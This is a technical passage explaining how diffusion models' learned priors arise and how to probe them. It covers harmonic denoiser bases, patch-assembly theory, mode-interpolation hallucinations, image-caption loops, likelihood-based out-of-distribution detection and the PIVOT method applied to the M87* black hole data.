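When a network has plenty of training data, the effects of the data and the architecture are mixed. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) changed the training images and kept the architecture. They took two sets of faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with no images in common and near-duplicates removed. They trained one denoiser on each set, then used both to generate faces from the same starting noise.

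With up to 100 images per set, each network reproduced faces from its own set. With 1,000, the outputs resembled particular training faces but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces, which no longer resembled any image in either set. The results were similar with photographs of bedrooms and with a second convolutional architecture.

For most starting points, replacing every training image made almost no difference, though some pairs of pictures diverged about halfway through the denoising and ended as different faces. So with enough data, the prior no longer depends much on which photographs the network saw.

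The networks' agreement doesn't show that their shared prior is correct, because both had the same architecture and could have made the same mistake. Any demographic skew in the full collection would also appear in both training sets, so both networks would learn it. Kadkhodaie and colleagues take the realism of the faces as a sign that the architecture suits photographs, though they note that realistic samples don't guarantee an accurate prior.

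### Patterns that survive denoising

To find out what the architecture contributes, Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined the denoiser's Jacobian, the table of how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes slightly. Its eigenvectors are patterns of light and dark that the denoiser rescales without otherwise altering. The scaling factor, or eigenvalue, is close to 1 for a pattern that the denoiser keeps and close to 0 for one that it removes as noise. For a network without additive constants, such as the ones they used, these patterns and factors describe the whole output:

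D(xₜ) = Σ λₖ ⟨xₜ, eₖ⟩ eₖ

Here eₖ is a pattern, λₖ is its factor, and ⟨xₜ, eₖ⟩ measures how much of the pattern the noisy image contains. Both the patterns and the factors change with the input.

The Jacobian is connected to the prior because, for an ideal denoiser, it equals the posterior covariance divided by σ². The denoiser therefore keeps the patterns in which the possible clean images differ from one another. If the only candidates are the grey and striped patches, they differ only in the pattern down, up, down, up, so an ideal denoiser removes every other variation.

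In the network trained on 100,000 faces, the patterns were ripples that ran along the contours of the face and across its smooth areas. The finer the ripple, the more strongly the network suppressed it. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call such a set of patterns a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis. Mathematicians had already shown that such patterns are close to optimal for artificial images made of smooth regions with smooth boundaries. Networks trained on these images learned similar patterns, and their accuracy improved at close to the best possible rate as the noise decreased.

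A dataset of plain discs shows that the network itself is biased toward ripples. The cases above couldn't show this, because ripples were the right answer for them. The discs varied in horizontal position, vertical position, size, brightness and background brightness, so an ideal denoiser would keep exactly five patterns when the noise is low. After training on 100,000 discs, the network had learned those five, but it also kept ripples along the disc's edge and across the background. Some of the noise therefore survived as ripples that no training image contained. The number of extra patterns grew as the noise decreased.

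Kadkhodaie and colleagues also trained a network on faces whose pixels they had rearranged, using the same rearrangement for every face. An ideal denoiser would do as well on these as on ordinary faces, since it could put the pixels back, remove the noise and rearrange them again. The network did much worse on them. Like Ulyanov and colleagues' shuffled photograph, this shows a preference for pictures in which neighbouring pixels are related. The preference persisted after training on 100,000 examples that lacked this property.

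The ripples are specific to convolutional networks. Many newer generators use transformers, which divide an image into pieces and use a mechanism called attention to set how much each piece draws on every other. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (2024) reports that these networks do not show these harmonic patterns. The transformers that generalised well tended to attend mostly to nearby pieces, and forcing some layers to do so improved results when training data were limited. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) likewise found support for harmonic patterns in convolutional networks but not in transformers.

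### Pictures assembled from patches

Kamb and Ganguli derived a formula for what a convolutional diffusion model will generate. They started with two restrictions on such a network, locality and translation equivariance. Locality means that each output pixel depends only on a limited patch of the input around it. Translation equivariance means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, because the network uses the same weights at every position. They then found the denoiser with the smallest squared error on the training images under both restrictions.

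For each pixel, this denoiser compares the noisy patch around it with every patch of the same size from every position in every training image. It then averages the central pixels of those patches, giving more weight to closer matches. At pixel i, its output is

D(xₜ)ᵢ = Σ w_p c_p, with w_p ∝ exp(−‖Nᵢ − p‖² / 2σ²)

Here Nᵢ is the noisy patch around pixel i, p is a training patch, and c_p is the colour of that patch's central pixel. The formula is almost the same as the memorising denoiser's, with patches in place of whole images. Each part of the picture is drawn towards a training patch, but distant parts can be drawn towards patches from different images. Hu and colleagues built patches into their model on purpose, whereas here the patches follow from how convolutional networks work.

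Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has two training images, one entirely black and one entirely white. A perfect denoiser could generate only these two. A local denoiser that uses only the 3 by 3 block around each pixel can generate any black and white picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of its block. Stripes two pixels wide meet this condition because six of the nine pixels in each block match the central one, but stripes one pixel wide don't because only three match. The local denoiser can therefore generate stripes and blobs, although neither training image contains an edge.

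Kamb and Ganguli tested the formula by comparing its images with those that trained networks produced from the same starting noise. They had to calibrate only the patch size, which they found shrinks during denoising from most of the image to less than about five pixels near the end. The small test images were handwritten digits, items of clothing, photographs of objects and animals, and faces of 32 by 32 pixels. They measured agreement by r², the share of the variation in the network's pixels that the formula accounts for. The median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the dataset and network.

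The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, including trousers with three legs and shirts with three arms. In the last steps, the patches are too small to contain a whole garment, so a sleeve can form on one side regardless of how many there are elsewhere.

The edges of the image matter because convolutional networks usually surround it with zeros, which provide information about position near the border. When Kamb and Ganguli joined opposite edges instead, networks trained on digits produced something closer to a texture than to separate digits. On faces, the U-Net architecture matched a version of the formula in which patches can come only from the same position in the training images. Eyes and mouths are always in similar places in that dataset, and the U-Net can process a large enough area to determine each pixel's position.

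Attention layers break the locality assumption because they let any part of the image influence any other. For a U-Net with attention, trained on small photographs, the median r² fell to 0.77. The memorising denoiser scored 0.48 on the same images, so starting from the same noise produces a good deal of agreement even under the wrong theory. Most often, the network with attention seemed to turn the formula's patchwork into a coherent object, for example by separating an animal from its background. Kamb and Ganguli have no formula for this step, so their results don't yet explain how a large text-to-image model makes a whole village fit a spiral.

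*An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to networks that restore images directly. Its formula covers noise removal, inpainting, deblurring and MRI scans, and agrees with the trained networks' outputs to about 25 dB or better. At 25 dB, the typical difference is about 6% of the full brightness range, so the formula captures most of a restoration but can still miss visible detail.

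### Whether locality comes from the network or the photographs

Kamb and Ganguli treat locality as a restriction imposed by the network. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that it comes mainly from the training images. They studied the best linear denoiser, which estimates each clean pixel as a weighted sum of all the noisy ones. It is free to use distant pixels, but it gives most of the weight to nearby ones because their values are the most closely related in photographs. On specialised datasets, the weights form very different patterns. In their view, the architecture mainly captures whatever locality the data contain. A formula based on this idea matched a trained network's denoising better than earlier formulas did.

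In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) reject both explanations as incomplete. They trained slightly different U-Nets on the same 1,000 CelebA faces and gave each the same starting noise. One difference was the number of pooling layers, which shrink the image inside the network and so enlarge the area of the input that each output pixel depends on.

| Version of the U-Net | Generated images |
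|---|---|
| Three pooling layers (standard) | Fairly realistic new faces |
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training images |
| Two pooling layers | Highly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels (features computed at each position) | Blurred faces |
| Opposite edges joined | Images that ignore position |

The data were identical, so they can't have caused the differences. The size of the area can't have either, because it was the same for the standard network, the one with fewer channels and the one with joined edges. But the experiment used only 1,000 images. In Kadkhodaie and colleagues' tests, networks trained on that many images still partly copied them, so small changes to the network may matter less with 100,000.

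The rearranged faces are also evidence against an explanation based only on data. If a network learned which pixels are related from data alone, it could have learned this for rearranged faces too, even though related pixels were no longer next to each other. But convolutional networks did this badly. They benefit from local structure in photographs because their architecture already suits it.

Levine and Weiss also analyse simple denoisers for which the two contributions can be separated exactly. A diffusion model with a linear denoiser learns only the average of its training data and the correlations between pixels, and it always generates images from a bell-shaped distribution that matches both. They checked this by training such a model on CelebA, then training a second model on images generated by the first. Although the first model's blurry faces are very different from photographs,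 the two models generated very similar images.

In this case the architecture determines which of the data's numbers affect the output. Similarly, the output of a convolutional network that sees only patches depends on which patches the training images contain, but not on how those images arrange them over longer distances. This division between data and architecture may also help explain why bedroom and face models with the same design have such similar local statistics.

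*Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (2025) distinguishes the intermediate pictures that a denoiser's training covered from others that it also receives during generation. The paper compares diffusion transformers of several sizes with the ideal denoiser, which memorises its training examples. Larger models moved further from the ideal in the region that training did not cover, but not in the region that it did. Fitting the training examples well therefore does not determine how the network behaves elsewhere, and a guide image unlike any photograph is likely to put the network in the region that training did not cover.

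### Impossible pictures between possible ones

A new image can also be wrong. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on simple images that each contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. About 5% of the images it generated broke this rule, for example by containing two squares. Aithal and colleagues define a hallucination as an image with zero or negligible probability under the true data distribution. Because they wrote the rule for the dataset, they could recognise such images with certainty.

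They attribute the errors to mode interpolation. A mode is a cluster of probable images, and a model interpolates when it generates something in the empty space between two clusters. Their clearest evidence comes from data with one or two dimensions. They trained a model on numbers drawn from three narrow bell curves, then generated 100 million samples. Some samples fell in the gaps between neighbouring curves, where there was almost no training data. These samples became rarer with more training data or a wider gap. In two dimensions, with clusters arranged in a grid, the stray samples lay between adjacent clusters.

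Suppose the only valid values are −1 and 1, and they are equally common. The ideal denoiser is then D(x) = tanh(x/σ²), where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. At σ = 0.1, D(x) rises from −0.96 to 0.96 as x goes from −0.02 to 0.02, but a neural network tends to learn a gentler curve.

Suppose a value starts at 0.01 and a sampler that adds no fresh noise reduces the noise tenfold. The ideal denoiser moves the value to about 0.9, and on to 1 as the noise disappears. If the network has learned D(x) = 2x near the middle, the value only reaches 0.1. A sampler that stops there returns a number far from both valid values.

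Two solid squares are harder to explain by interpolation. Averaging two pictures pixel by pixel gives shapes at half strength, so the interpolation would have to happen in the network's internal representation, which is how *When to Lock Attention* (2026) describes it. Locality offers another explanation, because a patch on one side of the picture can develop into a square without any influence from a square on the other side. For Kamb and Ganguli's black and white images, interpolating between the pixels of the two images would give an even grey, whereas assembling patches gives solid areas of black and white. The repeated squares look more like patch assembly, although both mechanisms could operate in the same network.

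Aithal and colleagues also proposed a way to detect hallucinations. For valid images, the denoiser's estimate of the final image settles early, while for hallucinations it keeps changing late in the process. The detector measures the variance of the estimates over a range of steps and discards images whose variance exceeds a threshold. It removed over 95% of hallucinations and kept 96% of valid images. At these rates, if a batch of 1,000 images contained 50 hallucinations, the detector would discard about 48 of them along with 38 valid images.

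The detector doesn't need to know what is wrong with an image, but it responds only to how unsettled the output remains during generation, so it would miss an erroneous second square that the model settled on early. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) tests the detector on generated hands with missing or extra fingers, alongside a measure of whether the set of images the model can produce is unstable around a given output.

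Other researchers have tried to correct the smoothing itself. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes sharpening the score between modes using its second derivative. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that hallucinations are linked to smooth scores in image datasets too, and adjusts the score during generation.

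Smoothing also produces valid new images. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, showed that when training examples are spaced evenly along a line, a smoothed score makes the model fill in the points between them. If the line represents the brightness of a disc, those points are valid discs of intermediate brightness. If it runs from a hand with four visible fingers to one with five, they may be impossible hands. The smoothing is the same in both cases, and removing all of it would bring back the denoiser that can only copy its training images.

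## Methods for finding out what a model's prior contains

Researchers who have a denoiser's weights can examine its Jacobian, or run the same restoration program with a differently trained model. Those who can only submit inputs have to infer the prior from the outputs, and the sampler, the input and the test itself all affect the result.

### Repeated draws from one input

The simplest method is to give a model the same ambiguous input many times, with different random noise each time, and count what appears in the outputs. Suppose an upscaler produces 50 enlargements of a tiny picture of a face. All 50 have a dark background and two eyes, and 30 show a smile. The input evidently doesn't determine whether the face is smiling, and 60% is an estimate of the posterior probability of a smile.

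Features that appear in every portrait are harder to interpret because they could come from the input or the prior. The background may be dark because the outer pixels of the input are dark, while the two eyes may be there because practically every face in the prior has them. The tester can check by changing the input. If brightening the outer pixels brightens the background, the input determined the background. If two eyes appear whatever the input, even a picture of a teapot, they come from the prior.

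Many features depend on both the prior and the input. Bayes' rule measures the input's contribution, because the posterior odds of a feature are its prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Suppose a model can also generate faces without any input, and 60 out of 100 of those faces smile. When it is given a particular input, 90 out of 100 smile. The odds of a smile are 1.5 without the input and 9 with it, so the input multiplied them by 6. If 90 out of 100 faces had smiled in both cases, the input would have contributed nothing to the smile, even though most of the portraits generated from it had one.

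An upscaler can't run without an input, but one can average over many inputs:

Σ p(x|y) p(y) = p(x)

The sum is over all measurements y, weighted by how often they would occur if images followed the prior. The difficulty is choosing inputs with those weights. A test set with too many smiling faces will make smiles seem more common under the prior than they are.

Small samples can also mislead. An interpretation with a posterior probability of 10% has a 12% chance of being absent from 20 draws, and a feature that never appears in 100 draws could still have a probability of about 3%. The sampler also has to return images in the right proportions, which PULSE did not do with cats and dogs. The random seed has to vary because one seed can produce similar pictures for unrelated prompts, as Midjourney's default images show.

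Averaging a model's generated images pixel by pixel gives a blur. *Diffusion Mental Averages* (2026) describes a way to get a sharp average from a diffusion model. The method adjusts several samples of starting noise together so that their denoising paths converge, first in overall layout and then in detail. The result can show which features are central to the model's representation of a concept. It doesn't show how much the model's images ordinarily vary, because the method adjusts the noise to make them agree.

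### Chains of regeneration

A regeneration chain uses the model's own outputs as inputs, so the tester has to choose only the first one. The tester degrades a picture, has the model restore it by posterior sampling, then degrades the result and repeats. After enough rounds, the pictures are distributed according to the model's prior, whatever the first picture was.

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) proved this for people who learn a language from one another. Each learner hears some utterances, infers the language behind them, and produces utterances for the next learner. The language corresponds to the image x, and the utterances to the measurement y.

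The proof has two parts. Suppose that the images already follow the prior. Degrading them produces measurements with probabilities p(y), and restoring each one by a random draw from the posterior gives a new image x′ with probability

Σ p(x′|y) p(y) = Σ p(y|x′) p(x′) = p(x′)

The first step follows from Bayes' rule. The second holds because the probabilities of all measurements x′ could produce sum to one. A round of degrading and restoring therefore leaves the prior unchanged.

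The other part shows that chains with a different starting point also approach the prior. The sequence is a Markov chain because each image depends only on the one before it. If the number of possible images is finite, any image can eventually lead to any other, and the chain does not cycle with a fixed period, a standard theorem guarantees that it approaches the same distribution from any start. Griffiths and Kalish explain that the starting point is only one piece of information, while the prior affects every round. They also point out that the procedure is a form of Gibbs sampling, a common method that redraws each variable in turn given the current values of the others.

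Suppose there are two types of image, a common one with a prior probability of 90% and a rare one with 10%, and the degradation replaces each image with a description that names the right type 70% of the time. If the description is "rare", the posterior probability of the rare type is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.27), or 20.6%. If the description is "common", the posterior probability of the rare type is 4.5%. A chain that starts from a rare image gets the description "rare" 70% of the time, so the chance that the next image is rare is 0.7 × 20.6% + 0.3 × 4.5% = 15.8%. This chance falls to 10.4% after two rounds and to about 10%, the prior probability, after three.

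More accurate descriptions slow the chain down without changing where it ends. If the description is right 99% of the time, the rare type still has a 40% share after 10 rounds and takes 42 rounds to fall below 11%. But if the description is always right, a chain that starts with a rare image never leaves that type.

The result also depends on whether the tester records images or descriptions. Once the chain has settled, 10% of the images are rare, but 34% are described as "rare" because 30% of the common images get the wrong description. Counting descriptions instead of images would more than triple the apparent share of the rare type.

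### When a chain misses the prior

The result holds only if the restoration program draws from the posterior. Griffiths and Kalish found that when learners choose the most probable language instead, the outcome also depends on how much information passes between them. In the two-type example, the rare type should end up with 10% of the images. At 70% accuracy, the common type is more probable whichever description arrives, so a program that chooses the most probable type eliminates the rare one after one round. At 95% accuracy, the most probable type is always the one named in the description, so the chain switches from common to rare as readily as from rare to common, and each type ends up with half the images.

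The program must also model the degradation correctly. If it treats descriptions as 90% accurate when they are really 70% accurate, it gives the word "rare" too much weight, and the rare type's frequency settles at about 20%, twice its prior probability.

A chain can also get stuck when the degradation never varies. If the tester shrinks each picture by averaging, and the upscaler's output always shrinks back to exactly the same small picture, every round starts from the same measurement. The chain then only produces repeated draws from one posterior. Adding fresh noise to the small picture or masking different pixels each round lets the chain move.

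A diffusion model nearly meets all these conditions if the tester repeatedly adds Gaussian noise to a picture and has the model remove it. SDEdit does this once. The model learned to remove this kind of noise, and the same model does every restoration. If each round adds only a little noise, though, the chain may need very many rounds to turn one kind of object into another.

### Loops of pictures and captions

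The best-known experiment of this kind alternates between two models. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. Stable Diffusion XL generated a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described it in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt.

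To get varied starting points, the researchers had a language model write scene descriptions of up to 30 words. They ran a search that repeatedly replaced the least distinctive description, and kept 100 after 2,000 rounds. They ran each description through 100 rounds of the loop at each of seven settings of LLaVA's temperature, which controls how random its wording is, for a total of 700 runs.

One run started with a prime minister studying strategy documents during a fragile peace deal. The pictures changed to show people reading in a library, then a luxurious room, and finally one decorated in red. Other runs ended with stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors or city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues call the results "visual elevator music".

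They converted each description into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured change as the cosine distance between lists, which is 0 for lists that point in the same direction. By the end of the runs, the distance from the starting description was about 0.85 at low temperatures and 0.87 at high ones. The distance between consecutive descriptions levelled off after about 20 rounds, at 0.13 for low temperatures and 0.22 for high ones.

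A clustering program sorted the 700 final descriptions into 12 groups. When the researchers analysed the 100 descriptions from each temperature separately, they found between 14 and 20 groups. They take the smaller total as a sign that runs at different temperatures reach the same endings. But the full set includes every set of 100, so it can't contain fewer distinct groups than any one of them. The total of 12 must depend partly on how the method decides when to stop dividing. The repeated lighthouses and cathedrals are better evidence of convergence than the number of groups.

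Further runs combined four image generators with four describing models, with 40 starting points for each pair. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the meaning changed from step to step, and the choice of generator for 0.2%. About 85% was due to neither. The researchers measured these changes in the descriptions, so the describing model affected the measurements directly, while the generator could affect them only through what that model wrote about its pictures. The figures also cover only the size of the changes, not which motifs appeared, so the small figure for generators doesn't show that they have little influence on the motifs.

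### Why a loop of two models reveals neither prior

Hintze and colleagues attribute the motifs to training data and suggest that such loops could uncover hidden biases in that data. They compare their loops to Griffiths and Kalish's result and to experiments in which people pass material along a chain. In one experiment, people learned a mathematical relationship from the previous person's answers, and the chains drifted towards a rising straight line regardless of what the first person had seen.

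The proof does not carry over to a loop of two separately trained models. It requires the probabilities of descriptions given images and of images given descriptions to come from one joint distribution, so that each restoration exactly reverses the degradation. Stable Diffusion XL learned which images fit a caption and LLaVA learned which text fits an image, but they learned from different data, so there may be no joint distribution that matches both.

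Suppose, as an extreme case, that the generator draws a storm whenever the caption mentions one and never otherwise. The captioner adds a storm to its description of 5% of calm pictures and leaves it out for 1% of stormy ones. After many rounds of captioning and generating, the share of stormy pictures is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.01), or 83%. The generator's prior for storms doesn't affect this figure, because the caption alone determines whether the generator draws one. The captioner's prior doesn't determine it either, since any pair of error rates in the ratio of five to one gives the same 83%.

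The experiment's instructions could have had this effect. Hintze and colleagues asked LLaVA to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms", which may have encouraged it to mention dramatic light and grand buildings. The 50-word limit removed unusual details that might have kept a run on its original subject. The generator used classifier-free guidance at the default weight of 7.5, so its pictures followed the captions more strongly than posterior samples would.

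The runs may also have been too short to show how often each motif appears in the long run. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic* reports that loops of up to 1,000 rounds settled after about 100, then sometimes switched suddenly to another motif several hundred rounds later. If such switches are rare, the motif at round 100 still depends on where the run started. Counting motifs at round 100 therefore measures how many of the chosen prompts lead to each one, which can differ greatly from how much time a long run spends on it.

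High similarity between consecutive images is a poor test of whether a loop has settled. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), the loop starts with either a prompt or a photograph of a face. The similarity between consecutive images was generally above 0.75 from the second round onwards, so the researchers chose to use a single loop in their main experiments. A single loop may be enough for their purpose, but consecutive images are also similar in a chain that moves slowly towards the prior. In the example with 99% accurate descriptions, a rare image leads to another rare image 91% of the time, although the chain is still far from the prior.

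*Learning How To Ask* (2024) attributes the drift in these loops to details the generator adds. A prompt such as "a happy day" leaves most of the picture open, so the generator fills it in, and the next caption records some of the added details as if they had been requested. In one example, a wedding photo shoot gradually became an ordinary walk in a garden, and every picture along the way suited the original prompt. Loops that started with a picture stayed closer to it, since a detailed picture leaves less to fill in than a short phrase.

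### Scoring how probable a picture is

Some models can directly calculate a picture's probability density. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that this score can fail completely as a test of whether a picture resembles the model's training data.

Most of their experiments used Glow, a type of model called a normalising flow. A flow turns an image x into a list of numbers z through a series of reversible steps, and training makes z look like Gaussian noise. The density of the image is then

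log p(x) = log p(z) + log |∂f/∂x|

Here f is the whole series of steps, and the last term accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Researchers usually report the result in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values in the image. A lower figure means a more probable image.

The table shows the average scores from two Glow models. Each model scored test images of the kind it was trained on and images of a kind it was not trained on.

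| Training images | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar test images |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |

Both models gave the unfamiliar images a higher density. The gap for house numbers was 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits across the 3,072 pixel values in each picture. The geometric mean density of the house-number pictures was therefore about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of new photographs of the kind the model had learned. Pictures of a single uniform colour had an even higher density, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles.

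Two kinds of model other than Glow, a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, also rated house numbers above the photographs they were trained on. Averaging five separately trained Glow models or stopping training earlier made almost no difference. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers gave the photographs a lower density than the house numbers.

### Why unfamiliar pictures can score higher

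Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the stretching term because it was much higher for house numbers, while log p(z) was slightly lower, as expected. They then trained a version of Glow in which the stretching term is the same for every image, but house numbers still scored higher.

Their explanation is that the house numbers have roughly the same average as the photographs but vary less around it, so they "sit inside" the photographs. If both sets have the same average x₀, the difference between their expected scores is approximately

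½ Tr[∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_new − Σ_train)]

The matrices Σ describe how much pixel values vary in the unfamiliar and training images, ∇² is the curvature of the log-density, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the product. If the log-density curves downwards around x₀ and the unfamiliar images vary less than the training images, both factors are negative, so the result is positive. For the version of Glow with constant stretching, the formula predicts a higher score for house numbers whatever weights the network has learned. This fits with the finding that averaging five models did not help. Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation crude, but it also correctly predicted that making pictures greyer would raise their scores.

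The effect is easier to calculate with a bell-shaped prior. Suppose each of 3,072 pixel values has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying them all by 0.8 lowers the average of ½‖x‖² from 1,536 to 983, which raises the log-density by 553 nats, or about 0.26 bits per dimension. Yet the prior would almost never produce such a faded picture. Across its samples, ½‖x‖² has a standard deviation of only 39, so the faded picture is 14 standard deviations below the mean.

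The same effect explained why searches for the most probable image returned cartoons and blank pictures. A model that gives plain shapes a high density may therefore still almost never generate them.

One remedy is to look for scores that are unusually high as well as unusually low. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) uses a typicality test from a 2019 paper by Nalisnick and others. For a single picture, the test calculates

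h(x) = |−log p(x) − H|

where H is the entropy, the average of −log p over the model's own samples. The faded picture above would get 553, far more than an ordinary sample. The paper reports significant improvements in detecting unfamiliar pictures, which were house numbers and images of a single uniform colour. But typicality compares only one number per picture. With the bell-shaped prior, a picture in which half the values are 0 and the other half are √2 has exactly the expected score, although it looks nothing like a random draw.

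Nalisnick and colleagues also mention two remedies other researchers had proposed. One was to show the model unfamiliar pictures during training, which helps most if the tester knows what kind to expect. The other was to train an ensemble of models with a different objective and combine their scores into a new statistic.

### Checking how well a model reconstructs a picture

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) notes that a diffusion model's likelihood has the same limitations as other likelihood scores, even when it is calculated exactly. A popular alternative is reconstruction error. The tester adds noise to a picture, has the model remove it, and measures the difference between the result and the original. The method assumes that a model reconstructs familiar pictures better than unfamiliar ones.

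The tester has to choose a threshold. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) applies the method to the states and actions of a decision-making system instead of images, and sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of the errors on training data. At the 95th percentile, the test will also flag about 5% of the training examples. The paper recommends measuring the error at several noise levels, since each level removes a different amount of information.

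Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, point out that models may reconstruct unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones, or better. This is an obvious risk with plain shapes. Suppose a denoiser replaces each pixel with the average of the 3×3 block centred on it. Inside a flat square, it reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 0.1 to 0.033 and changes nothing else. In a photograph of fur, it reduces the noise by the same amount but also blurs the hairs, so the fur has the larger error. Real denoisers are more sophisticated, but they also find fine texture harder to recover than flat areas.

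Javid and colleagues combine reconstruction error with a measure of how sensitive the denoiser's intermediate features are. They evaluate detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. The combined method's AUROC was on average about six percentage points higher than that of the strongest existing methods. Other recent detectors don't use reconstruction and instead rely on what happens while noise is added to the picture.

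Each of these detectors returns a single score, which can correctly identify a picture as unfamiliar but doesn't show which part of the prior is wrong.

### Testing a specific change to the prior

Wang and Bouman designed a method called PIVOT to answer that question. The tester proposes a way in which the prior might be wrong, and the program estimates how much of that change a measurement supports. It works in three stages:

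1. The tester defines a family of altered priors, p(x|a). When a is 0, the images are the original training images, and larger values add more of the proposed change, up to a maximum at 1. The program trains a diffusion model on images with random values of a. It hides the value in a fifth of the training steps, so the model also learns the mixture of all the altered priors.
2. For a new measurement, the program draws 25 images from the posterior, using the mixture as the prior.
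3. For each of these images, the program calculates how probable the image is under every value of a, and averages the results.

The last stage uses the formula

p(a|y) ∝ p(a) E[p(x|a) / p(x)]

where p(x) is the density under the mixture and E is the average over the posterior samples. Values of a that make the sampled images more probable than they are under the mixture gain weight. The program evaluates 101 values of a, and without the mixture it would need a separate round of posterior sampling for each of them. Diffusion models don't provide exact densities cheaply, so it uses an approximation from the denoiser's errors. On the black hole priors, this approximation closely matched a calculation that took 26 times as long.

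Suppose there are three candidate priors for the grey and striped patches, in which stripes have a probability of 1%, 25% or 50%, and all three are equally plausible at first. The camera reads 0.9 for the second pixel, which is about 1,800 times more likely if the patch is striped than if it is grey. The three priors then have posterior probabilities of about 1%, 33% and 66%, so the reading supports a prior in which stripes are more common. If the camera records only the average of the four pixels, the reading is equally likely under all three priors, so each stays at one third and the result is no evidence for or against the original prior.

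One reason to ask about a specific change is that weakening the whole prior doesn't work well. A common way to weaken it is to raise every density to a power below 1, such as 0.5. For a bell-shaped prior in many dimensions, a power of 0.5 doubles the typical squared distance from the centre, so almost all the new samples lie outside the region of the old ones. When Wang and Bouman tried this method on their black hole prior, the images became unrealistic instead of more varied.

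They first tested PIVOT on an artificial problem with a known answer. The prior was a mixture of 100 bell curves in 1,000 dimensions, with 250 noisy measurements. The proposed change moved the curves in a direction that the measurements could detect strongly, weakly or not at all. In all three cases, PIVOT recovered the shape of the correct distribution over a, apart from the random error expected from a limited number of samples.

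### Looking for magma chambers

The next test was a simulated seismic problem. Earthquake waves travel at different speeds through different rock, so their arrival times depend on what lies underground. Wang and Bouman simulated 49 earthquakes and 20 receivers in an area of one square kilometre. The original prior contained only flat layers of rock, and the proposed change added an ellipse, like one a magma chamber might produce.

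PIVOT found the chamber when there was one, estimated its size accurately, and added nothing when the ground had only flat layers. Two methods that adjust the network to the measurement, one of them using patches, detected that something was there but blurred it into its surroundings. Another prior, trained on curved layers with faults, added geological features that did not exist.

The simulations also included ground unlike anything in the family. In one case, the ground had curved layers and faults, and a few local features lined up with the shape of an ellipse. PIVOT detected a mismatch and added elliptical features, although the ground contained no chambers. In another, the unfamiliar structure was too fine to affect the arrival times, and the measurement gave little support to any change. A high value of *a* therefore means the proposed change improves the fit, but some other change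 might explain the measurement as well or better.

Measurements also can't check what the altered prior adds to the null space. Wang and Bouman show that a badly chosen family can fit the data better while making the true image less probable. They therefore want the tester to propose only changes that would make scientific sense.

### The black hole M87*

The Event Horizon Telescope is a network of radio observatories that measured the black hole M87* on four days in April 2017. Each pair of observatories records one component of the picture, and the atmosphere and equipment add errors at each site. The analysis combines measurements from three or four sites so that these errors cancel. The measurements are sparse, so the reconstructed picture depends heavily on the prior, which here comes from simulations of gas and magnetic fields around a black hole.

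Wang and Bouman tested for an extra patch of light and an elliptical ring because both correspond to open questions about M87*. To see what values of a are normal, they ran PIVOT on 64 simulated observations that followed the original prior. The table gives the percentile of the real observation's average a among the averages for the simulated observations.

| Day in April 2017 | Extra patch of light | Elliptical ring |
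|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96.9 | 51.6 |
| 6 | 96.9 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 95.3 | 87.5 |
| 11 | 89.1 | 73.4 |

On the first two days, only two of the 64 simulated observations, the same two each day, supported an extra patch more strongly than the real observation of M87* did. The measurements in those two simulations constrained the picture poorly, so their posterior samples had patches of light scattered all over it, even with the original prior. The samples for M87* were similar to one another, and the patch was almost always southwest of the ring. It appeared there on all four days and became fainter over time.

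The patch's consistent position matters because the altered prior allowed it anywhere around the ring. Wang and Bouman suggest that the light could come from material flowing outwards in a jet. The percentiles alone are moderate evidence. On 11 April, seven simulated observations scored higher than the real one, and the four days share the same object, telescopes and simulations, so they are not independent tests. The same error in the assumed forward operator every day might also produce light in a consistent place. As the seismic test showed, PIVOT can also use a shape from its family to represent something else.

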